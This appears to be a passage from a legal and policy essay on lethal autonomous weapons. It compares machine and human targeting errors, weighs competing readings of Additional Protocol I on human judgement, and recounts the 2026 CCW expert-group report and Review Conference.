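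Whether that exchange is acceptable depends on one's ethics. Sparrow objects in *Robots and respect* that Arkin's standard of doing better than people typically do relies on a controversial and essentially consequentialist view that results decide what is right. A critic who thinks each civilian is owed a proper effort to identify them would also have to reject soldiers who make no such effort.

### Whether "no worse than a soldier" is a legal test

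The law requires the people responsible for an attack to take feasible precautions and act reasonably on the information available to them. No rule makes a weapon lawful because it matches the average soldier. The inspector general found no violation of the law in Kabul, although everyone who died was a civilian. In Kunduz, the American commander concluded that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but not that they had committed a war crime, a label the military typically reserves for intentional acts. A machine that matched the human record would therefore reproduce some lawful mistakes and some breaches.

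Article 57 makes the comparison legally relevant because it requires attackers to choose means that minimise civilian harm. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* gives the example of a commander who wants to destroy an enemy command centre where five to ten civilians work. A bomb would kill all of them, while a drone would kill three to five. The paper argues that the commander would have to use the drone unless there were an overriding military reason to save it for another mission. CNA likewise suggests that autonomous weapons could become a "feasible precaution" if they attacked the wrong people less often than other weapons.

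That argument assumes that the drone is lawful. A critic would say that the drone makes the cleaners the objects of attack, whereas the bomb harms them incidentally. The article replies that the commander directs both weapons at the command centre, and that the drone only executes a process. This reply fails if each strike is a separate attack, as the ICRC holds, because the commander expects some of the drone's strikes to hit civilians.

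Even if the reply succeeds, the legal comparison is with the other options available for that attack, including waiting for a better view. Using a drone might be better than bombing a building but still be unlawful if trained soldiers could feasibly capture the building with less harm. "No worse than a soldier" makes more sense as a minimum standard for a government to set before it buys a weapon.

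### A trial that would compare them fairly

CNA recommends that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons attack the wrong people. Battlefield records alone would not be enough, because an army may send machines to open country and soldiers into towns. A fair trial would randomly assign the same scenarios to an autonomous weapon, to soldiers with their normal equipment, and to soldiers with the best available decision support and preparation. Independent testers would write the scenarios, keep them secret from the manufacturer, and include realistic numbers of civilians, people trying to surrender, and an opposing team free to use decoys.

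Testers should give the soldiers and the machine the information and time each would have in war. A second round with equal information could then show whether a difference came from judgement or from better sensors. The testers would also have to compare errors at the same level of military success, because a machine that never fired would hit no civilians but would also destroy no targets. If the soldiers destroy 80% of the real targets, the testers could set the machine's firing threshold so that it also destroys 80%, and then compare how many civilians each attacks.

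If soldiers wrongly attacked 2% of the civilians they encountered and the machine 1%, testers would need about 2,300 independent encounters per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 0.2% and 0.1%, they would need about 23,500 per group. Repeats of one scenario would not count as independent. The results should also show who was attacked and how often errors came in clusters.

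Soldiers in an exercise know that nobody is trying to kill them, so the trial would probably understate the errors that Arkin attributes to fear. A second stage could run the software during real operations without letting it fire, and record what it would have attacked. Independent investigators would then visit a random sample of places where the soldiers or the software had chosen to strike, and some where both had held fire. Without these visits, the trial would depend on the kind of military records in which misidentification was found in only 4% of cases.

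## Whether the law requires a human to judge, and what states have agreed

Even if a fair trial showed that a machine attacked fewer civilians than soldiers do, using it might still be unlawful. That depends on whether the law requires a person to make the judgements behind an attack, or only that the attack meet the legal standards. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, frame this as a question of how far the law permits people to rely on autonomous functions for targeting decisions and judgements.

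### The law as addressed to people

The ICRC holds that the rules on attack apply to the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. A weapon is a tool, so it cannot have a legal duty or breach one. People may use software to gather facts, but they must reach the legal conclusions themselves, for instance that a truck is a military objective or that the expected harm is not excessive. If software outputs "not excessive" and an officer activates the weapon for that reason alone, no person has applied the rule, even if the output is correct.

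The philosopher Peter Asaro reached a similar position in a 2012 article in the International Review of the Red Cross, arguing that the rules on distinction, proportionality and military necessity implicitly require human judgement. He uses this requirement, together with the human rights to life and due process, to derive a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a person has determined, in each case, that the force is morally and legally legitimate. The appeal to due process suggests a comparison with courts, where few people would accept a program as the judge in a murder trial just because its verdicts usually matched those of human judges.

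A committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) took the same view in a draft resolution it adopted unanimously. It thought that judgements reflecting ethical considerations require "uniquely human judgement", so at least a minimum of human control is indispensable. This is the opinion of European parliamentarians and is not binding on any army.

The drafters of Additional Protocol I may have assumed that people would judge without meaning to make it a rule, which weakens the argument that the law implicitly requires human judgement. When they wrote it in the 1970s, no machine could have judged whether civilian harm was excessive, so they had no reason to choose between people and machines. A defender of the argument can answer that they settled for terms as open as "excessive" and "feasible" because they expected a responsible person to apply them.

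### The law as a test of the attack

Schmitt, who criticised the ICRC's guidance on direct participation, replied in 2013 to campaigners who had called autonomous weapons inherently unlawful. He argued that whether an attack is lawful depends on how a force conducts it, so even a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians could be used lawfully where there are no civilians, such as in a remote stretch of desert.

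In *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error) in the Law of Armed Conflict*, a 2020 article in International Law Studies, Eric Talbot Jensen finds no rule that a person must make the decision to select and engage a target. He argues that a machine that can meet the legal standards may make that decision, and that states should keep developing such machines because they might comply with the law better than people do.

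This position fits the purpose of the rules, since a family living next to a target has the same interest in a correct decision whether a person or a machine makes it. It is also consistent with the fact that hardly anyone considers warship guns unlawful when they pick out incoming missiles by themselves.

Jensen's view fits less well with how courts apply the proportionality rule. The judges in the Galić case asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected. If software made the only forecast, the court would have no commander's expectation to examine. Jensen's supporters could answer that the court can still ask what a reasonable person with the weapon's information would have expected, even if no real person had it. That answer works for deciding whether the attack was lawful, but it helps much less in deciding whom to punish, because a war crime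 normally requires a person with a guilty mind.

### The law as a limit on users

Wood, writing in December 2025, holds that the principle of distinction governs how weapons are used. A rifle cannot tell a civilian from a combatant, and no lawyer objects to it on that ground, because the duty to distinguish falls on the soldier who fires it. Wood argues that the same should hold for autonomous weapons, and so asks when a user may deploy one, not whether the weapon itself can distinguish. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* likewise treats the drone it discusses as a tool that the commander directs.

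On this view, whether using a weapon is lawful depends on what the user knows about the weapon and the place where it will be used. An excellent weapon can be unlawful in a market town if its user has no evidence of how well it works there, even though a crude one can be lawful in an empty desert. A commander would need to know the false positive rate, the likely share of civilian vehicles in the area, and how closely the conditions match those of the trials.

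The difficulty is that a single use of a weapon can cover many strikes. A soldier who fires a rifle has one target in view, but a commander might activate a thousand munitions over a province for a month. A commander who knows that this deployment is reasonable on average still knows little about whether any one strike is. Wood's position therefore depends on the unsettled question of what counts as one attack and when it begins.

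### "Those who plan or decide upon an attack"

The Protocol comes closest to identifying who makes the judgement in the phrase that opens Article 57's list of precautions. Other rules either refer to someone else or do not specify anyone.

| Rule in Additional Protocol I | Whom the text names |
|---|---|
| Article 36, legal reviews | "a High Contracting Party", meaning a state |
| Article 48, distinction | "the Parties to the conflict" |
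| Article 51(5)(b), proportionality | Nobody: the attack "may be expected to cause" harm |
| Article 57(2)(a), precautions before an attack | "those who plan or decide upon an attack" |
| Article 57(2)(b), cancelling an attack | Nobody: "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended" |

The phrase "those who" gives the ICRC and Asaro their best textual support. It must refer to people, because the sentence imposes duties on them and a machine cannot have duties. But it does not say that a person must decide on each object the weapon strikes. The rule on cancelling an attack does not specify who must cancel it, so a munition that broke off its attack by itself when a bus appeared would seem to satisfy the wording.

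Schmitt and Jensen can point to the rules that name nobody, but Article 57(2)(a) is harder for them to explain because it places a duty on "those who" decide upon an attack. If a machine really does decide and counts among them, the duty falls on something that cannot have duties. If the phrase refers to the people who launched the machine, their conduct must meet the legal standard. The second reading is far more sensible, and it brings Schmitt and Jensen close to Wood's position.

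Wood's position fits the part of the article that requires planners to "refrain from deciding to launch" a disproportionate attack, since a commander who activates a weapon is deciding to launch an attack. It fits less well with the duty to verify "the objectives to be attacked" because, as Sari argued, nobody can verify a particular radar before it has been detected.

The ICRC and Wood disagree about the weapons but agree on much of the law. Both treat the weapon as a tool and require a person to make the legal judgement before activation. They disagree about what that person must establish. The ICRC wants the user to have judged every strike the weapon could make, while Wood asks whether the user was entitled to deploy it at that place and time. Applying the two positions to three cases shows how much this difference matters.

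| Case | ICRC and Asaro | Schmitt and Jensen | Wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weapon searches for an hour in desert where the commander has confirmed there are only enemy tanks | Probably lawful, because a person could judge every possible strike | Lawful | Lawful |
| In a town, software judges whether each strike would be excessive. The commander knows its excellent record in similar towns | Unlawful, because no person made the judgement | Lawful if the strikes meet the standards | Depends on whether the record is good enough |
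| The same weapon in the same town, but the commander knows nothing of its record | Unlawful | Probably unlawful, because the commander took too little care | Unlawful |

The positions clearly diverge only in the second case, and no army has published such a record. To satisfy all of these writers, a commander using today's weapons would confine them to places and types of target that a person can judge beforehand. The dispute will matter far more if software becomes able to weigh civilian harm well.

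### From guiding principles to a draft text

States took up the question in 2013, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to hold informal expert meetings, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The first was in 2014, and the more formal Group of Governmental Experts followed in 2017.

In 2019 the states agreed on eleven guiding principles. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) quotes the most important one, that "human responsibility" for decisions on the use of weapons "must be retained". The states' reason was that accountability cannot pass to a machine. Another principle is that the technology should not be treated as if it were human.

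However, a person can be responsible for a result without having made the judgement that led to it, as the owner of a guard dog can be responsible for every bite without having chosen whom the dog bites. A state could accept the 2019 principle and still let software judge each strike, provided an officer answered for the results. The principle is compatible with all the positions described above, which may be why it won consensus.

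In its 2023 report, the group went further and stated that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. It listed limits on targets, duration and area among the ways to ensure compliance. Later that year, the states gave the group a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty.

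The chair, Robert in den Bosch, turned the proposals into the rolling text. At an online meeting on 28 May 2025, he raised the central legal question of whether the law always requires direct human control when a weapon selects and engages a target. *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025) describes the meeting.

By December 2025 the text from the GGE on LAWS called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Context-appropriate" lets the amount of human involvement vary, so a gun at sea would need less than a drone over a town. It also lets each state decide what is appropriate. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the chair had moved this requirement out of the part of the text that restates existing law. The move matters because a requirement outside that part may be only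 a proposal, not a rule that already binds states.

Human Rights Watch (2026) objected in January, among other things, that the draft did not make clear that a lack of human control was a reason to prohibit a weapon. It also objected that the draft no longer included an instruction for states to ensure that a weapon's effects were adequately "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using it.

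### The report of 4 September 2026

The group met formally for 30 days over three years, and much of the final text took shape in the last two. On 3 September the chair circulated a new draft without a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing and other issues. In United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day, he explains that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but replacing it with "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. He therefore removed the whole paragraph and left it for possible future negotiations.

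The next evening he proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run late without formally missing its deadline. The report, which UNODA (2026) lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, is dated 4 September, although the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

Paragraph 25 characterises autonomous weapons as a combination of weapons and other components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) points out that earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. Those drafts would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. Under the adopted wording, a sensor or an analysis program might count as part of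 an autonomous weapon simply because it can supply data to one. The chair said the new wording meant the same as the old, but Sari doubts it.

This breadth matters because judgement in a network may be spread across several computers. One may flag an object, a second may confirm it and a third may choose the munition, and the arrangement may differ from strike to strike. A rule that covered only the munition would miss most of the judging. But, as Sari notes, a broad definition might require states to review equipment that nobody thinks of as a weapon.

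The table shows the rest of the agreement as the chair and several delegations described it to the preparatory meeting that followed. It also lists what they and Human Rights Watch said was missing.

| Subject | What the report contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Restrictions on systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law | References to design and development, to other international law and to ethics |
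| Judgement | Control and human judgement are necessary for compliance with the law | Practical guidance on applying them, and limits on a system changing its own mission parameters |
| Reliability | People must be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of a system in different circumstances | References to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability |
| Legal reviews | Reviews, which Türkiye reads as each state's own affair under its own obligations | When and how to review a system after a modification |

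The account of the deletions comes mainly from Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening provisions that had wide support. Human Rights Watch is a campaigning organisation, but Austria, Switzerland and Panama also complained of deletions. Austria added that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

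Shortly before the adoption, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked delegates to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The chair and the United States afterwards spoke of "control and human judgment", and the word order matters because only the judgement is clearly human. A timer that switches a weapon off, or software that keeps it inside its search area, could arguably count as control under that wording. Italy's delegate said people exercise human judgement and control "directly or indirectly", which seems to include limits that a commander sets before launch.

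The chair changed the draft's wording on reliability because it is hard to ensure that anyone actually understands a system. Under the new wording, it need only be possible to understand the system. Suppose an engineer at the factory knows that a munition confuses cranes with howitzers in fog, but the commander who activates it does not. The munition's effects can be understood, but the commander, who has to make the legal judgement, hasn't understood them. The deleted sentence, which referred to "those responsible for their use", would have covered this case better.

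The gap on reviews also matters in practice, because an army can retrain a network every week. France and the United States both named modified systems as a topic for further work, so states can fully support the report and still disagree about whether each update needs a new review.

### What states put on record

Hours before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate read out a statement that, according to the United Nations transcript, refused to recognise the text as settled custom and made several other reservations. Türkiye understands the references to control and human judgement as setting no legal standard beyond existing law. It does not read them as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It takes the word "must" to reflect only obligations that each state already has. It also holds that the text does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters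 that a person has authorised beforehand.

That last point is close to Wood's position, since the person makes the judgement when setting the weapon's parameters and the weapon then operates within them. Austria told the preparatory meeting that humans must always remain in control over autonomous weapons, which is closer to the ICRC's position. Both states joined the same consensus, so the agreed phrase does not settle which reading of the law is correct. A lawyer who cites the report in support of either reading will find that a state has rejected that reading on the record.

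A lawyer could still argue that the report is evidence of how states understand the existing rules, since treaty interpretation takes account of later agreement among the parties. But the Convention and Additional Protocol I do not have all the same parties, and Panama stressed that the elements are not binding. It seems safest to treat the report as proof that no state present was willing to defend attacks without any human judgement, and as weak evidence of anything more specific.

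The United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting also shows what the main participants wanted to happen next. The table adds the positions they took in November.

| Participant | View of the law | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Existing rules apply, and states should spell out how | Voluntary, non-binding norms, a mandate of several years, and expert subgroups |
| Russia | Existing law applies in full, and each state should choose its own form of human control | Further discussion, without new prohibitions or restrictions |
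| China | Rules for new technologies should continue to develop within the Convention | A mandate acceptable to everyone |
| Austria | States need legal clarity, because differing national interpretations could undermine the law | Negotiation of a binding protocol |
| ICRC | Existing law already requires human judgement, but new rules are urgent | A treaty with clear prohibitions and restrictions |

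Russia opposes a treaty, but its statement called human control an important element in ensuring compliance. It also said that autonomous weapons have great advantages under humanitarian law. Russia objects to letting anyone else specify what human control should involve. The American position is similar in effect but more detailed. The United States praised the paragraphs on human judgement as a critical advance and proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law.

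China said little in September. In a 2022 working paper, it had proposed banning a narrow class of "unacceptable" weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop after activation. That ban would cover almost no weapons now in use, so other states can infer little from China's general support for new rules about which rules it would accept.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations had grown by the time the Convention's parties met in November. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour, including 70 of the Convention's 128 parties, or about 55%. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published during the conference, gave a higher figure. According to Jurist, that figure includes states that were only open to negotiating, so the difference between the two counts doesn't show that 22 governments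 changed their minds.

Neither figure was enough under the consensus rule. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs the technology. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) warned on 18 November that states had to act at once to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

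On 21 November the conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. The states put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting is complete. The group will recommend one or the other, and the parties will then have to agree.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are reasonable. A mandate to elaborate the instrument itself goes further than the earlier one, which covered only "elements" of an instrument. But states choose words differently depending on whether the words will bind them. A state that expects a voluntary framework may accept a strict sentence on human judgement and then refuse to make it law. One that fears a treaty may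 weaken every sentence in case it becomes binding. The argument over "shall" in September was an early example of this problem.

States that want a treaty have other routes. Panama suggested using Article 8 of the Convention, which lets a majority of parties call a conference on a new protocol. That conference would probably also work by consensus. Willing states could also negotiate outside the Convention, as they did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, but South Africa and South Korea warned that this would fragment the law. A separate treaty could be much stricter, but the United States, Russia and China would probably not join, just as they have not joined the ban on anti-personnel mines.

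### A ban on weapons that target people

The strictest proposal before the drafters is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC (2026) wants to prohibit systems "designed or used" to target humans directly. Human Rights Watch wants the same ban and another on systems that inherently operate without meaningful human control. The September report contains neither a ban on weapons that target people nor a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature.

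Supporters of the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people argue that it would remove the hardest judgements from machines. A weapon that may strike only tanks and radars never has to determine whether a person with a rifle is a fighter or a guard, whether someone has a continuous combat function, or whether a soldier on the ground is dying or taking aim. Reviewers could also check whether a target profile represents people much more easily than whether human control was "context-appropriate".

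Another argument, from dignity, doesn't depend on error rates. Asaro's appeal to the right to life implies that a person should not die because sensor data matched a profile, even if the match was correct. Critics reply that a soldier killed by an artillery shell gets no individual consideration either, though in that case nobody singled the soldier out. The argument won't persuade people who care only about the number of deaths.

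Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons that target people object that it would cover attacks in which the legal judgement is easy. Uniformed soldiers advancing across open ground with no civilians nearby are lawful targets, and a commander could confirm this before activating a weapon. The ban would also protect soldiers unevenly, because it would forbid a drone from selecting an infantryman but allow it to select a tank with three people inside. This difference has a legal basis, since a tank is military by nature and the weapon need not classify its crew.

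The ban could also lead a force to use a weapon that harms more civilians. Suppose an army repeatedly attacks infantry near a village. A drone, piloted or autonomous, would harm one civilian per attack on average, and artillery would harm four. Jamming grounds the piloted drone, but not the autonomous one, in 30% of attacks. Under the ban, the army would use artillery in those attacks, and the average would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9 civilians per attack, compared with one if autonomous drones were allowed.

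That calculation assumes that the number of attacks stays the same. The ban would save lives if cheap autonomous drones raised the number of attacks by more than 90%. If they tripled it, for example, they would harm three civilians for every 1.9 harmed under the ban. The ban would also look better if the army waited for the jamming to stop instead of firing its guns. There is too little evidence from actual wars to settle this.

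A ban on drones that strike soldiers without an operator's approval would also be hard to enforce. A banned drone and a permitted one may differ only by a line of software, so inspectors could not tell them apart in a warehouse, and an army under pressure could convert one into the other overnight. The ban would still affect what lawful manufacturers sell, how armies train and what courts punish. But a force that respected it would have to trust its enemy to do the same while each side was jamming the radio links the other's operators need to approve strikes.

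Past bans are a mixed precedent. In 1995 the same Convention produced a protocol against blinding laser weapons before armies had used them widely, which supports the ICRC's argument for acting early. But those lasers offered little that other weapons did not, whereas armies in Ukraine are already competing to make drones that work without a radio link. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines greatly reduced their production and use, but in 2025 five European neighbours of Russia announced that they would leave it.

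What a ban would change depends on how existing law is read. If Asaro is right that a person must approve the force in each case, a ban would mostly write down what the law already requires. If Jensen is right, it would take away a lawful option, and states would need a policy reason to accept it. States often write treaties to clarify an existing duty, so the ICRC's call for new rules does not prove that the old ones permit such weapons.

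A narrower rule might permit autonomous attacks on soldiers only where the user had confirmed that no civilians were present and that friendly troops were close enough to accept a surrender. It would still allow the open-ground case and rule out a swarm that searches a valley for days. But the commander would have to make the judgements that a complete ban avoids, and make them before launch, even though the people targeted may surrender or be wounded after the drones have left.
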